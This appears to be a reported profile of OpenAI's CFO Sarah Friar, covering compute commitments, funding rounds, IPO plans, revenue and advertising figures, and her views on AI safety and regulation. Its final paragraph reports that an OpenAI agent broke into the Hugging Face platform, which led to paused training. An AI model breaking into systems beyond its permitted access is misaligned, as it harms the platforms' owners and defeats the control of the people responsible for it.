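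Friar wrote in a January 2026 blog post that "securing world-class compute requires commitments made years in advance," as quoted in Tech Newsday's *OpenAI finance chief says 2026 will be about “practical adoption”*. She discussed this again in September on the podcast Grey Matter. According to a Chinese transcript that 赵 published in *OpenAI CFO*, she compared the spending to building railways and said her team was already working on the years 2030 to 2035. She also said that OpenAI does not buy capacity blindly and hope demand appears.

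On the same podcast, she said that computing equipment she had bought a year earlier would now sell for three to five times what it cost. If so, overbuying poses little risk to OpenAI at the moment, though prices during a shortage are a poor guide to what the equipment will be worth once the industry's new data centres open.

Friar's main argument for spending more is that revenue has grown in step with compute. The table combines figures from her January post, as reported by The American Bazaar, LexisNexis and Knobloch in *OpenAI Triples Computing Power and Revenue*. The last column is calculated from the other two.

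| Year | Compute (gigawatts) | Annualised run rate ($bn) | Run rate per gigawatt ($bn) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 0.2 | 2 | 10 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 6 | 10 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | over 20 | about 10.5 |

An annualised run rate is recent revenue scaled up to twelve months. A company that takes in $100 million in a month has a run rate of $1.2 billion, even if it earned only $700 million in the past year. Knobloch reported OpenAI's $20 billion run rate as annual revenue, but the company's actual revenue for 2025 was reportedly about $13 billion. That was still more than the $11 billion Friar had said in a CNBC interview that February was possible, according to TelecomTalk.

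The ratio in the last column is very steady, but that doesn't show that compute caused the revenue, because a company with more customers also buys more compute. Both effects are probably real, since a shortage of chips limits what OpenAI can sell. Three years of data from a boom can't show that the next gigawatt will bring in another $10 billion.

### Raising the money

OpenAI has raised most of the money for this by selling shares to private investors. These are its main funding rounds since Friar joined:

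| Date | Amount ($bn) | Private valuation ($bn) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | 6.6 | 157 |
| March 2025 | 40 | 300 |
| March 2026 | 122 | 852 |
| December 2026, not yet closed | 20 sought | 1,250 sought |

In October 2025, current and former staff also sold shares at a $500 billion valuation, but that money went to them, not the company.

The three completed rounds total about $169 billion. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts OpenAI's total funding at $178 billion, so roughly 95% of it has come since Friar arrived. The March 2026 round alone raised about four times as much as Saudi Aramco's IPO, which was for years the largest in history. Altman has also courted investors and suppliers, and the excitement about AI made both their jobs easier.

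The latest round has been harder. In early October OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. It has since lowered the valuation and the amount it wants, and is still struggling to raise the $20 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited by Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Even the reduced valuation is 47% above the March one, so investors are resisting a steep increase.

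### The backstop remark

By November 2025, OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion on compute over eight years, according to Altman. At a Wall Street Journal event on 5 November, Friar said the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps governments to help finance its chips. She described the government's role as "the backstop, the guarantee, that allows the financing to happen".

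A backstop here is a government's promise to cover lenders' losses if a borrower cannot pay. Lenders who face less risk charge less interest. On a $10 billion loan, for example, cutting the rate from 9% to 6% would save the borrower $300 million a year. Lenders will also fund a larger share of a project's cost, so the company needs less money from shareholders. But taxpayers would bear much of the loss if OpenAI's plans failed, while its shareholders would keep most of the gains if the plans succeeded.

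Within hours, Friar wrote on LinkedIn that her use of the word "backstop" had "muddied the point" and that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure. She said she had meant that government and the private sector both need to help build up American industry. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, responded that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", though he doubted that anyone had asked for one. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, but said it had discussed loan guarantees for building chip factories in the United States.

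Friar's remark was more than a poor choice of word, because she had explained on stage how a guarantee would make borrowing cheaper. But there is no public evidence that OpenAI had requested a guarantee for its own data centres. In a letter to the White House nine days before her remark, it had instead proposed extending a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres.

### Reported differences with Altman

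In April 2026 The Information reported that Friar had told colleagues OpenAI would not be ready to go public that year, while Altman wanted an IPO as early as the fourth quarter. Later that month The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed internal targets for users and revenue, and that Friar had told other leaders she was worried about paying for future compute if revenue did not grow fast enough. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. Altman and Friar dismissed the Journal's report in a joint statement, saying they fully agreed on buying as much compute as they could.

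Friar gave a more careful answer in an interview on 30 April. "We feel like we're beating our plan at the highest level," she said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products* (2026). But she said the business was "not perfectly forecastable across every single metric" and she didn't want to claim it had hit every target. OpenAI declined to give revenue figures.

The joint statement and the reported worry could both be true, because a CFO can agree that a company should buy all the compute it can afford and still disagree with the chief executive about how much it can afford.

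### When will OpenAI go public?

On 8 June 2026 OpenAI said it had confidentially submitted the document a company needs for an IPO. It had not decided when to list. A few days earlier, on the podcast All-In, Friar had described an IPO as just another way to raise money, according to Shortform's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar on IPO, AI Rivalries, New Device* (2026).

She was more specific with staff. On 19 August she told a company meeting that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if its business kept growing fast. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) relays this from CNBC, which got it from two people familiar with her comments. The same sources quoted her as calling the IPO "another fundraise", which matches what she had said publicly in June. She also told staff not to worry if OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, listed first, which it did in November.

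According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026), Friar told the same meeting that OpenAI's run rate had risen 35% since the start of July, and that its run rate from business customers had risen 50%. The 35% figure is plausible, because the run rate was about $40 billion by then, which implies roughly $30 billion at the end of June. Sacra puts second-quarter revenue at $6.7 billion, or about $27 billion a year, and a growing company would have ended the quarter somewhat above its average.

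Less than four weeks later, Altman publicly called a market debut "ill-advised", according to Randall's *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (2026). He had just joined other AI leaders in calling for slower development. Within days, Friar was again describing an IPO favourably and stressing that OpenAI had plenty of cash, the Chinese news service 财联社 reported in *OpenAI首席财务官安抚市场* (2026).

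This looks more like a difference in emphasis than an open dispute, because Altman's objection did not necessarily rule out a listing the following year. In December, the plan was still to list in 2027, which is closer to the timetable The Information had attributed to Friar than to the one it had attributed to Altman.

### Revenue below target

OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target. Forlini attributed these figures to a Wall Street Journal report based on anonymous sources. They imply a target of a little over $60 billion. The Journal partly blamed a poor reception for GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model. OpenAI replied that its run rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter but would not explain how it calculates run rates.

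OpenAI could miss that target and still reach its projected 2026 revenue of about $35 billion, a figure reported in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Sacra's figures for the first two quarters add up to $12.4 billion, so OpenAI needs about $22.6 billion in the second half, an average annualized run rate of about $45 billion. Its run rate rose from about $40 billion in the summer to $50 billion by the autumn, so it could get there even without further growth. The slowdown matters more for 2027, when OpenAI has to pay for compute it ordered when it expected more revenue.

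OpenAI also expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, more than it had planned, according to a report in The Information that Forlini cited. A source familiar with its finances told her that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet. That would last nearly three years at the current rate, but spending is still rising.

OpenAI has responded internally by focusing on sales. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) describes a December memo in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff to put near-term revenue ahead of measures such as weekly users. He also asked them to plan six months ahead instead of two years. Friar can't plan compute on a six-month horizon because she has to commit to it years in advance.

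### Advertising

Friar has been one of the main public defenders of advertising in ChatGPT. In mid-2025 she told The Irish Times that 95% of users were on the free plan and that OpenAI would use its expensive subscriptions to support them. By January 2026 the company was introducing ads. At Davos that month, she said OpenAI's mission was to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay", as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026). Ads help keep a free version available, and they are also the most obvious way to earn money from people who will never subscribe.

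OpenAI's advertising business reached a run rate of $1 billion in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI says ads biz reached $1B revenue run rate* (2026). In early December, Friar said it had since grown from $2 billion to $3 billion in less than a month. She spoke at Axios' San Francisco summit, according to iProUP's *OpenAI gana millones con la publicidad de ChatGPT* (2026), and Axios (2026) had listed her as a speaker there for 3 December.

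The $3 billion figure comes from a single day, Cyber Monday, one of the busiest online shopping days of the year. It means that OpenAI sold roughly $8 million of ads that day. Friar said the day was exceptional and it was too early to know whether the pace would last.

Even the $2 billion figure is hard to confirm from outside. iProUP reported that the research service AdClarity estimated advertisers spent $70.7 million on ChatGPT in October. That comes to about $850 million a year, less than half of Friar's figure. The estimate doesn't disprove hers, because it may miss many of the 89 markets where ChatGPT shows ads.

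OpenAI will almost certainly miss its advertising forecast for 2026. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published in April, a single unnamed source said the company had forecast $2.5 billion from ads for the year, rising to $100 billion in 2030. Even on the generous assumption that ads earned money at an annual rate of $1 billion from January to August and $3 billion from September to December, the 2026 total would be under $1.7 billion. The 2030 forecast assumes 2.75 billion weekly users, and ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion.

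### Her views on safety and regulation

Friar accepts that AI carries risks, but she doubts that holding the technology back will reduce them. In 2025 she told The Irish Times that she was worried about deepfakes and that other technology was the most likely way to stop them. She argued that with enough "good people on one side" AI could remain safe, "but you're not going to be able to keep it in a box". She wanted companies to be careful about what they release and to work with governments and researchers.

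She welcomed regulation in principle but warned that rules for such a young and fast-moving technology can go too far. She said the EU "does need to be careful and mindful". She spoke shortly before new EU duties for makers of general-purpose AI models took effect that August. OpenAI would have to comply with them, so it had an interest in lighter rules. Her warning about overregulation may still be right, but she didn't name a rule that she thought went too far.

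In September 2026, after Altman and other AI leaders had called for a slowdown, Friar said she wasn't worried about one. According to 财联社, she argued that AI development elsewhere in the world would continue even if the leading companies stopped, and that if progress had to slow, OpenAI would still base its next steps on a strong return on investment. She said she did not fear that AI agents would use weapons of mass destruction to kill people, but that safety needed to be taken seriously.

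Her argument is stronger against one company or country stopping alone than against an international agreement, which would try to stop the others too. It also suited her position as CFO, because she was trying to reassure investors and had large compute bills to pay whether or not development slowed.

By December she was emphasizing restraint more. She said investors' two main concerns were trust and how OpenAI would make money. She added that the company would be willing to delay a model it judged too powerful and not yet ready, according to *OpenAI CFO直言* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 中财网. This is compatible with her remark about the box, because a company can delay one model without believing that anyone can contain the technology permanently.

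OpenAI had recent reasons to make such a promise. 中财网 noted that one of OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face earlier in the year, and that the company had since paused some training over safety concerns. The promise also helps OpenAI commercially, since customers and governments are more likely to buy from a company they trust. But delaying a model would cost OpenAI sales while it is trying to revive its growth. Friar did not say who would decide that a model was not ready or what test the model would have to pass.
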